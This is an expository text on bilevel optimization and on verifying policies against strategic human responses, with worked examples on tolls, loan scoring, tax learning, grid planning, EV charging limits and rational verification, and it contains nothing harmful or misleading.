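Here F is the leader's payoff and f is the follower's. The follower's best responses to x form a set S(x). Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, points out that this can describe the problem of a leader who has a model of the follower, even if there is no real game between them. An engineer verifying a policy is in this position. Unlike a fixed model, which uses the same y for every x, a bilevel model recalculates y for each x.

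Suppose 10,000 drivers a day use a road while it is free, and the operator can charge a toll of up to $10. If the operator treats use as fixed, a toll of t dollars earns 10t thousand dollars, so the best toll is $10 and revenue is $100,000. But suppose the trip is worth a different amount to each driver, spread evenly between $0 and $10. Drivers pay only if the trip is worth more to them than the toll, so use falls to 10 − t thousand and revenue in thousands of dollars is

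t(10 − t)

When drivers respond to the toll, revenue peaks at $25,000 with a $5 toll and falls to zero at $10. Maximizing revenue under the fixed model leads to the $10 toll, which empties the road and earns nothing. If the specification is "revenue is at least $20,000", every toll from $2 up passes under the fixed model, but only tolls between about $2.76 and $7.24 meet it once drivers respond.

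Anticipating the response usually gains less than this. In a version of Stackelberg's model, two companies earn 12 − (q₁ + q₂) dollars on each unit, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. If each takes the other's output as given, each produces 4 units and earns $16. If the leader anticipates the follower's response, it produces 6 units, the follower cuts back to 3, and the leader earns $18. With straight-line demand and equal costs, the leader always gains 12.5 per cent.

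### Optimality conditions, repeated responses and learning

The most common way to solve a bilevel problem is to replace the follower's problem with equations that hold only at its solution, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. In the toll example, drivers as a group choose their use y to maximise (10 − t)y − y²/2, where y can't be negative. The conditions are

10 − t − y + μ = 0, μ ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, μy = 0

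The multiplier μ is positive only when drivers would choose a negative y if they could. The last condition means that either y is zero or μ is zero, in which case y = 10 − t. The operator can now choose t, y and μ together in a single optimization problem.

Salas explains that this works if the follower's problem is convex and its constraints are well behaved. Convexity rules out a choice that beats all nearby choices but isn't the best overall. Suppose a commuter prefers leaving at 7 or 10 to leaving at any time close to either, and likes 7 best. The optimality conditions hold at both times, so a solver might pick 10 as the commuter's departure time because it suits the leader.

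Each condition like μy = 0 is a choice between two cases, so a follower with 30 of them has up to about a billion combinations. Standard software handles the choice with a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and a large number M:

μ ≤ M(1 − z), y ≤ Mz

If M is too small, these limits exclude some of the follower's real best responses, and the solver may return the wrong policy. For fully linear problems, *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows that engineers can compute a large enough M efficiently. But it cites a proof that checking whether a given M is large enough is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to check this in all cases.

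Even linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that solves every case. Checking a given policy is much easier. If the follower's problem and the specification are linear, the engineer can use linear programming to solve the follower's problem, and then again to find the worst outcome among the follower's best responses.

Another approach is to let the two sides respond in turn. The engineer finds the leader's best choice for a fixed y, recalculates y, and repeats. In the toll example, with use fixed at 10,000, the operator charges $10, use drops to zero, and then no other toll looks better. In the two-company example, the outputs approach 4 and 4, and the leader never earns the extra $2. Repeated responses, like retraining, lead to a stable point, which can be far from the leader's best choice. They better suit a market of many small firms,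 none of which can lead.

Two-level reinforcement learning trains one algorithm to set the policy while others learn to respond to it. It can handle problems too large or irregular for the KKT method, but the engineer usually can't prove that any of the algorithms has found its best choice.

### Ties and small changes in payoff

A follower who is indifferent between two actions can make the leader's result unpredictable. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two parallel roads. The first costs a driver 1.0 plus its toll, and the second costs 1.2 plus its toll. The planner wants low congestion and some revenue, without extreme tolls.

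In the planner's model, the best tolls are 1.60 and 1.40. The planner's cost is then 0.382 if 41 per cent of drivers take the first road, but drivers have no reason to split that way because both roads cost them 2.60. If the second road costs drivers 0.01 more than the planner thought, they all take the first, and the planner's cost rises to about 1.25. It rises to about 0.81 if the first road costs 0.01 more, because they all take the second.

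When followers have several equally good responses, an optimistic model assumes they choose the one that is best for the leader, and a pessimistic model assumes they choose the worst. *Scholtes relaxation method for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2021) calls the pessimistic version more realistic because it doesn't rely on the follower to cooperate. It is also the natural choice for a safety guarantee, but it is harder to solve. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) explains that an optimistic problem with a suitable convex follower problem reduces to a single level, while a pessimistic one in effect has three, because the modeller also has to find which of the follower's best responses harms the leader most.

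A pessimistic problem may not have a best solution. In Yu's example, the planner can set the second toll slightly below 1.40 so that everyone takes that road. As the toll gets closer to 1.40, the planner's cost falls toward 0.806, but at exactly 1.40 the tie returns and the worst-case cost jumps to about 1.25.

Real drivers also ignore small differences. Yu therefore allows any division of traffic that leaves drivers at most 0.10 worse off than their best choice would, and calculates the range of results for the planner. The worst case in this table is Yu's best case plus that range.

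| Tolls on the two roads | Planner's cost, best case | Planner's cost, worst case | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 and 1.40 | 0.382 | 1.246 | 0.864 |
| 1.60 and 1.20 | 0.391 | 0.840 | 0.449 |
| 1.60 and 0.50 | 0.762 | 0.990 | 0.228 |
| 2.00 and 0.00 | 1.063 | 1.200 | 0.137 |

Lowering the second toll from 1.40 to 1.20 hardly changes the best case but cuts the worst case by a third. Yu focuses on the range, but the tolls with the smallest range have a worst case of 1.200, nearly as bad as at the tie, so an engineer who needs a guarantee should look at the worst case instead.

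Small mistakes can matter even without a tie. In the $5 toll example, suppose 200 drivers pay although the trip is worth slightly less than $5 to them. Together they lose about $20, but the operator gains $1,000. Near people's best choice, a fairly large change in behaviour costs them very little. Yu proves that if the follower has a single best response and can lose up to ε, the leader's result varies by at most

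2L√(ε/μ)

where L is how fast the leader's payoff changes with y, and μ now stands for how sharply the follower's payoff drops away from its best. Because of the square root, making followers' mistakes a hundred times cheaper narrows this limit only tenfold.

With several followers, y has to be an equilibrium among them, and there may be more than one. Suppose a hospital group wants two suppliers to share a reserve depot. If both join, each gains $10,000 a year, but a supplier that joins alone loses $4,000. Both joining is an equilibrium, and so is neither joining. Under an optimistic model, the hospital group needn't pay anything, but under a pessimistic one it has to offer one supplier a subsidy of more than $4,000. That supplier then joins whatever the other does, and the other gains $10,000 by joining too.

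### Applicants who change their data

A bank that scores loan applicants is a leader with many followers. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, applicants may change their payment patterns to get a better score. Those patterns may then no longer predict repayment. Strategic classification is the problem of designing a score that accounts for such changes.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who score above 70. The loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and raising a score by one point costs $100 without making repayment any likelier. If the bank sets the cutoff at 70, people who start between 60 and 70 will pay to reach it and get loans too. If it sets the cutoff at 80, only people who started above 70 will reach it, so the bank lends to the people it wanted. But those who started between 70 and 80 have to spend up to $1,000 to get a loan that the bank meant to give them anyway.

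The result also depends on the assumed cost. If a point costs only $50, the cutoff of 80 lets in everyone above 60. Some score increases also reflect real improvements. Paying off debts may make an applicant a safer borrower, but moving money between accounts before applying doesn't.

### Tax rules learned by simulation

The AI Economist, a 2020 project by Zheng and colleagues, used two-level learning to design income taxes. Simulated people learned to gather materials, build and trade, while a planning algorithm searched for taxes that would raise the product of equality and productivity. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to companies that charge income groups different prices. Its planner taxes each company's profits according to how unequally the company serves those groups. The companies then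 choose their most profitable prices, and customers decide whether to buy.

| | Insurance: welfare score | Insurance: customers who don't buy | Credit: welfare score | Credit: customers who don't buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.572 | 13.7% | 0.416 | 17.3% |
| Simple linear tax | 0.575 | 12.0% | 0.392 | 15.9% |
| Learned tax | 0.633 | 12.1% | 0.477 | 21.8% |
| Collusion, no tax | 0.851 | 33.5% | 0.709 | 39.5% |

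The learned tax raised the welfare score by about 11 per cent in insurance and 15 per cent in credit, compared with no tax. In the credit market, more low-income customers took out loans, but so many others stopped borrowing that the total fell. The score multiplies companies' after-tax profit by how equal the groups' participation rates are, and leaves out what customers gain from buying. Collusion therefore scores highest, even though at least a third of customers buy nothing under collusion. Modelling best responses can't correct for what the score omits. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their fairness measure can reward excluding everyone equally.

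### Power lines and batteries

*A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (Kanazawa, Hoshino and Furutani, 2026) compares a bilevel model with a fixed one. In its simulation of a small grid, three generators, each with costs of $50 per megawatt-hour, learned to bid for profit. A standard planning tool that assumed they would bid $50 recommended no new lines. When the generators then bid strategically, one used the congestion to raise its average bid to almost $94, and the total annual cost came to $138.39 million.

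A planner that learned together with the generators added 76 megawatts of capacity to one line, and the total cost fell by about 8 per cent, to $127.70 million. The standard tool did almost as well, at $127.85 million, when it assumed bids of $90, a figure Kanazawa and colleagues had chosen from earlier simulations of strategic bidding. A fixed model with a realistic response built in therefore achieved nearly the whole saving here. The results come from one representative training run for each case, so the $0.15 million difference may be due to chance.

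When the planner could upgrade any of six lines, it chose two, and the dominant generator's average bid fell from about $92 to $76. The second line left that generator with less congestion to exploit. A fixed model can't show this benefit, because its bids stay the same whatever the planner builds.

*A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models a battery owner as the leader, who chooses bids, and the market as the follower, which clears in response. The owner can't see the other participants' costs, so the model replaces the rest of the market with a price that is either fixed or depends on the battery's trades. With fixed prices from 2019, the method earned between 5 and 21 per cent more than two alternatives in New York City. Nobody reacts to the battery in this version, so the gain comes from training the forecasts for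 profit instead of accuracy.

Their method also earned more when the battery moved the price. But in the linear version of that test, each megawatt sold lowered the price by $10, while in the French market it took roughly a gigawatt to have a similar effect. The test shows the method can handle price impact, but not how much a real battery would gain.

### A simulated firm with too much power

A learning algorithm can solve its own problem correctly and still misrepresent a market. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, trained an algorithm to hire workers in a standard job-market model. The model's equilibrium has 0.78 vacancies per unemployed worker, but the algorithm settled at about 0.1 and earned higher profits than in the equilibrium.

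This happened because one algorithm represented all the firms. When it advertised fewer jobs, wages fell throughout the market, and it learned to exploit this as a single dominant employer would. A real firm in a large job market can't lower wages that way. Modelling a million household batteries as one profit-maximising owner would cause the same error.

Chen and Zhang fixed this by holding the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers constant while the algorithm trained. They then calculated the ratio that its hiring would produce if every firm did the same, and repeated the process until the two agreed. They also had to raise the cost of a vacancy by a factor of

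1 + r/λ

where r is the interest rate and λ the share of jobs that end in each period. In their view, the algorithm otherwise ignores what the firm could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. With their figures of 0.01 and 0.0144, the factor is about 1.7. Both corrections together brought the ratio to around 0.78. With only the first, the algorithm hired too many workers, and with only the second, it still held wages down.

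They could detect the error because this simple model has a known theoretical answer. In a larger simulation without one, an engineer might take unusually high profits as a sign that training had gone well. If the market has more than one equilibrium, their method can also end at different ones depending on the starting guess.

### Wrong goals and imperfect responses

A bilevel model replaces the assumption that people don't react with the assumption that they have particular goals and reason perfectly. Critics can reasonably object that the new assumption may be just as wrong. The toll example gives a way to test this objection. Suppose the operator believes that each extra dollar deters 1,000 drivers, and so charges $5.

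| Drivers lost for each $1 | Revenue at $10 (fixed model) | Revenue at $5 (bilevel model) | Highest possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 500 | $50,000 | $37,500 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 1,500 | $0 | $12,500 | $16,700 |
| 2,000 | $0 | $0 | $12,500 |

The bilevel model gives the better toll if the real response is between two-thirds and twice the strength assumed. Below that range the fixed model does better, and above it both tolls earn nothing. So a rough estimate of the response is much better than none, but a large overestimate can be worse than none.

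If the operator knows only that the number lies between 800 and 1,400, it can choose the toll with the highest worst-case revenue. That toll, about $3.57, guarantees roughly $17,900, while the $5 toll guarantees only $15,000. If the original estimate of 1,000 is right, choosing the lower toll costs the operator about $2,000.

The model can also be wrong about what followers know when they act. In a small example in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (2022), the leader's best choice is x = 1 if the follower must decide before learning an uncertain quantity. If the follower can decide after learning it, x = 1 may leave the problem with no permitted solution, and the best choice becomes x = 1.5.

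Good evidence shows that people often don't respond as a simple model predicts. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split $10 with another, and both get nothing if the other person rejects the offer. Someone who cares only about money would accept one cent, but in experiments since the 1980s people have often turned down offers of less than about a fifth of the total. They may be reasoning well about a goal that the model leaves out, such as being treated fairly. Professionals, such as the owners of California's batteries, don't always find their best response either.

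One reply is to model the noise. In a quantal response model, people choose better options more often but not always. A common version gives option j, with payoff uⱼ, the probability

exp(κuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(κuₖ)

When κ is zero people choose at random, and as κ grows they approach perfect best responses. Thibodeau and colleagues model customers with a rule of this kind. Such a rule also removes the sudden jumps that ties cause. With κ = 5 in Yu's example, a cost difference of 0.01 shifts traffic from a 50–50 split to about 51–49, instead of moving every driver to one road. But the engineer has to estimate κ from past behaviour, and people may respond better as they gain experience with a policy.

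The alternative is to prepare for every response that is nearly as good for the follower as the best one. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) assume that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is below the best by less than δ, and that the follower picks whichever of these is worst for the leader. In the ultimatum game, if δ is $3, the follower might reject any offer below $3, so the leader offers $3 and keeps $7. They prove that under a mild condition, when δ is small, the leader's loss from this caution is at most proportional to δ.

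This also covers errors in the follower's assumed goals. If the engineer's estimate of each follower payoff is off by at most $1, the action the follower actually prefers can look at most $2 worse than the best action in the model. A δ slightly above $2 therefore includes that action.

The protection makes the leader's problem harder to compute. For games with a finite number of actions, efficient algorithms can find the leader's best strategy against a perfectly rational follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the robust strategy is NP-hard if the required accuracy is high. They also give an approximation method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

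The engineer still has to choose δ, and has to base it on evidence about the people the policy will affect. If some of them would turn down $4, a leader who prepared for a δ of $3 can offer $3 and end up with nothing.

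## What can be proved when participants react

A proof that covers more of people's possible reactions is safer to rely on, but fewer useful policies can meet its requirements. An engineer can require a policy to work whatever people do, or only when they pursue their own interests. The engineer can also measure how strongly people react and require the policy to work for reactions up to that strength.

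Suppose a thousand homes on one power line each have a 7-kilowatt car charger, and the line can carry 3 megawatts for charging. The specification "the load never exceeds 3 megawatts" holds only while at most 428 chargers, or 42.8 per cent, run at once. An engineer who takes a figure of 30 per cent from last year's meter readings can prove the specification in a fixed model, where the load is 2.1 megawatts. But a cheap night tariff may then lead 60 per cent of the homes to charge at midnight, which would raise the load to 4.2 megawatts.

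### Proofs that cover everything people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterministic models of people. These models give no probabilities, so the verifier has to check the specification for every combination of behaviours. Here one combination has all thousand drivers charging at once, which violates the specification.

The operator can make the specification true by changing the equipment instead of predicting what drivers will do. It could connect only 428 homes, limit each charger to 3 kilowatts, or install a controller that never lets more than 428 chargers run. The proof then needs no information about habits, prices or rival companies, although it still depends on the equipment working and nobody bypassing it.

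Drivers wait longer in exchange for this certainty. If each car needs 10.5 kilowatt-hours a night, the line can charge all of them in three and a half hours. But if everyone returns from holiday with an empty 60-kilowatt-hour battery, charging takes 20 hours. The operator can guarantee that the line won't overload whatever people do, but not that every car will be full by morning.

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives two examples of how much caution is reasonable. A hospital lift should reach every floor where someone needs it, even if a child keeps pressing the button for the first floor. But it would be unreasonable to require a self-driving car to protect its passenger even when every other driver is conspiring to kill them, because the car's best policy would then be to stay in the garage.

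### The dispute over bounding human behaviour

Critics doubt that engineers can produce useful guarantees of this kind for systems that deal with people. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing. An analysis he cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of a failed Mars mission to software.

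Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats all involve people, so a strong guarantee would require precise models of human bodies and minds. The developer of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation wouldn't know whose minds to model, because a user could post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to anyone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares one proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

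Some of this criticism concerns stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. In a reply to Dickson, Agustín Martinez Suñe points out that their approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. A reader commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that Dalrymple's group proposes narrower guarantees, such as that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body.

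Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that engineers don't need precise models of people. A nondeterministic model can leave open what people will do, as long as it includes everything they might do. They add that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument seems weaker. JP Morgan's traders needed to find only a few bids that the market's software handled badly, whereas a verifier has to cover every possible bid. An AI system might also predict people well without giving engineers a model they can inspect.

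The usefulness of a guarantee based on bounded behaviour depends mostly on how people can affect the outcome. A driver can affect the power line only through a charger that draws at most 7 kilowatts, so the engineer can ignore the driver's reasons. There is no comparable limit on what a reader can do with a chatbot's answer. If the engineer allows for every possible use, almost any answer could lead to harm, and only a chatbot that never answers would pass. Markets are somewhere in between. California's price cap limited what sellers could charge in its real-time market, but a proof that the price would never exceed $250 would have been of little use to utilities that expected to pay $60.

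### Guarantees that hold in equilibrium

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) defines rational verification as checking which properties a system has if its participants choose strategies that form an equilibrium. The check therefore ignores behaviour that participants would have a reason to change. As in a bilevel model, the engineer has to state what each participant wants.

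Suppose the cars can charge in any of three periods during the night, and drivers left to themselves all choose the first, which starts at midnight. The operator offers a schedule that assigns a third of the homes that join to each period. Drivers find this a nuisance and would pay 20 cents a night to avoid it. If at least 700 homes join, the operator pays each of them $1 a night.

Everyone joining is an equilibrium, because leaving would cost a driver 80 cents a night. At most 334 cars then charge together, and the load peaks at 2.3 megawatts. But nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a driver who joined alone would have the nuisance without the payment. All thousand cars then charge at midnight. The specification therefore holds in at least one equilibrium but not in all of them.

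A proof that a guarantee holds in some equilibrium shows only that the policy can work. For example, PRISM-games, a program by Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues, can search for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Here it would find the one in which everyone joins, but that wouldn't rule out the other equilibrium. A safety guarantee normally has to hold in all equilibria, unless the operator can ensure that people reach a good one.

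The operator can remove the bad equilibrium by paying $1 to every home that joins, regardless of how many others join, so that joining is each driver's best response whatever the rest do. But the proof now assumes that every driver values the nuisance at less than $1. Drivers who value their convenience at more than $1 will charge at midnight, along with a third of everyone else. The line stays within its limit with about 140 such drivers, but 200 would raise the load to almost 3.3 megawatts.

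An equilibrium guarantee also doesn't cover the time before people reach equilibrium. If drivers take a month to learn about the payment, the line can overload every night during that month.

### The cost of checking equilibria

Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "every car that plugs in is eventually charged". Ordinary model checking examines what a system can do but does not account for what participants want. For LTL, the memory it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

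Rational verification can be much harder. If the participants' goals are also in LTL, the time it takes can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. At n = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and at n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Gutierrez and colleagues looked for easier cases. One uses GR(1), a restricted part of LTL for statements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things will keep happening". Another assumes that each participant wants the highest average payoff over the long run. They determined how hard it is to find out whether a specification holds in some equilibrium:

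| Participants' goals | Specification | Complexity | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | Time grows doubly exponentially |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | Memory grows polynomially, but time may grow exponentially |
| Average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | Same as above |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | A solution is easy to check but may be hard to find |
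| GR(1) | GR(1) | Fixed-parameter tractable | Polynomial time if the number of participants is fixed |

The same algorithms can check whether an LTL specification holds in all equilibria, because it does exactly when no equilibrium satisfies its negation. If participants care about average payoffs, this check is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL model checking.

Brice studies whether a leader's fixed policy guarantees that the leader's payoff will exceed a threshold against every rational response. With average payoffs, the problem is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find. In energy games, where each player has to keep a reserve from running out, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

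A stricter kind of equilibrium can be easier to check. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating after any possible history, which rules out threats that a participant wouldn't carry out. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) shows that in games with chance events and a fixed end, polynomial memory is enough to check for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, while checking for an ordinary one is harder.

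Proofs also get harder as the number of participants grows. If a thousand homes each choose whether to join, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. The charger example is manageable only because the homes are interchangeable, so the engineer can count how many join, which leaves 1,001 cases. This shortcut would not work if the homes had different cars, working hours and incomes.

A policy can also pass verification because no equilibrium exists. Brice describes a game with average payoffs in which the leader always gets zero. Because the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, the claim that the leader gets more than 1 against every rational response is vacuously true under the standard definition. Brice calls this "the temptation of chaos". The proposed remedy is to find the smallest ε for which an approximate equilibrium exists, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, and to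 check the policy against all such equilibria. In this game ε is 1, and the false claim fails the check.

### Allowing for a measured range of reactions

Engineers can measure how drivers behave even when they can't state what drivers want. If trials of a tariff suggest that at most 38 per cent of homes will charge together, an engineer can prove that the specification holds for every share up to 42.8 per cent and state that limit as a validity condition. But the trials cover only tariffs that drivers have already seen.

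*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) presents a way to extend such measurements to a new policy. It starts from conformal prediction, a method that uses past forecast errors to set a margin wide enough for, say, 99 per cent of future errors. This requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the statistics. A change of policy violates this condition because others react to it. The method therefore widens the margin before each change:

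rⱼ₊₁ = qⱼ + Mⱼ₊₁

Here qⱼ is the margin measured under the current policy, and Mⱼ₊₁ is the most that the change in policy could shift others' behaviour. The new policy must be safe for everything within the wider margin. After it has run for a while, the engineer measures again and repeats the process.

Suppose the forecast is that 28 per cent of homes will charge at the peak, and it is off by at most 4 percentage points on 99 per cent of nights. The engineer assumes that each cent cut from the night price raises that share by at most 3 percentage points.

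| Proposed change | Current forecast | Margin for errors | Largest shift | Highest share to allow for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents off at once | 28% | 4 | 15 | 47% | Rejected |
| 3 cents off | 28% | 4 | 9 | 41% | Accepted |
| A fourth cent off | 33% | 4 | 3 | 40% | Accepted |
| A fifth cent off | 35% | 4 | 3 | 42% | Accepted |

The 5-cent discount fails in one step but passes in three, because drivers reacted less than the engineer had to allow for. If the first 3 cents had attracted the full 9 points, the fourth cent would have failed.

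The result still depends on the assumed 3 points for each cent. If many charging apps switch to the night tariff only once it is 5 cents cheaper, their reaction won't show up in the first 4 cents of discount. A guarantee for 99 per cent of nights still allows the share to go above the range on about four nights a year.

### Errors that share a cause

Dalrymple and colleagues give a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that a world model stays right for n days. The bound comes from multiplying the probability that the model is right on the first day by the probability that it is still right on the second, and so on. It holds if the probability of a first error is at most ε on each day. A single change of policy can raise that probability on every later day.

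Suppose the model of charging has been wrong on one day in 10,000. The bound for a year is 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96 per cent. But suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the new tariff changes drivers' habits so much that the model is wrong on one day in ten. The probability of a year without an error is then

0.8 × 0.9999³⁶⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.77

The average error rate is about 2 per cent a day, which would make the chance of a year without an error less than 0.001 (0.98³⁶⁵). That is far too pessimistic, because nearly all the errors would occur in the one case in five. More data from before the launch would improve the estimate of the one in 10,000, but not of the one in five.

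Shared errors matter even more if the operator uses the tariff in 20 districts. If each district independently had a 23 per cent chance of an error during the year, the chance of errors in all 20 would be practically zero, but it is about one in five if drivers everywhere react to the tariff in the same way.

Backup systems can have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses, provided the failures are independent. An operator who uses two separate forecasts of charging may not get this protection if engineers trained both on data from before the tariff, because both could be wrong on the same night.

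Independence among the homes also matters. If each charger has a 30 per cent chance of running, regardless of the others, the chance that more than 428 run at once is less than one in a trillion. A discount that starts at midnight for everyone removes that independence, as a shared signal did for the million water heaters.

### Limits on size and time

The operator can protect the guarantee by limiting how many homes get the tariff. If at most 25 per cent of the homes without it charge at the peak, 237 homes can have it without overloading the line, even if they all charge together. The limit has to cover every home with a similar tariff, including a rival's customers. It should also be stated as a number of chargers, not a share, because 428 chargers would be only 28.5 per cent of homes if the line later served 1,500.

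Approval can also expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because the model has to predict less of the future, but the period must be long enough for the operator to see people react. Uber drivers took about eight weeks to adjust to a new fare, so an operator that expanded a release every week could reach everyone before people had finished reacting to the first stage.

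### Run-time checks

During each period, the operator has to check that the guarantee's assumptions still hold. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested in certain conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car has to detect the change and work out what it means for safe driving. Zou points out that this requires knowledge of causes, since a model that only predicts may have learned that two things occur together without learning what happens if one of them changes. The charging operator similarly needs to know why a reading is high, because a high reading caused by cold weather will pass, but one caused by the tariff will probably return every night.

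A check on each participant may miss a problem that they cause together. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that checks messages between AI agents against fixed rules while the agents negotiate. Checking messages this way is much less work than proving properties of every possible negotiation, and it is fast enough for live use. But if the charging operator checked only that each charger stayed below 7 kilowatts, every charger could pass while the total reached 7 megawatts.

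The check on the total also has to leave the operator time to act. Suppose up to 20 chargers can start each minute, and the operator needs three minutes to notice a problem and stop further starts. The operator then has to act when 428 − 3 × 20 = 368 chargers are running. That is well above the usual 300, so false alarms should be rare. But if 600 cars start charging at once at midnight, the line overloads before the operator can respond. A controller therefore has to enforce the limit of 20 starts a minute in addition to the monitoring.

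### Withdrawing a policy

If a check fails, the operator can withdraw the tariff, but drivers who have set their cars to start charging at midnight may not change the timers. The load could then stay high for weeks, just as people in the inflation example kept expecting 6 per cent after the planner had returned to 2. An engineer should therefore verify the backup against the behaviour the policy has produced. Going back to the old tariff would fail that test at first, while a controller that lets at most 428 chargers run would pass however the timers are set.

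The backup also has to restart charging safely. If an overload cuts the power and the power returns an hour later, every car still plugged in may start charging at once and overload the line again. The controller has to restart the chargers a few at a time and stop at 428, even if all the owners want to charge immediately.
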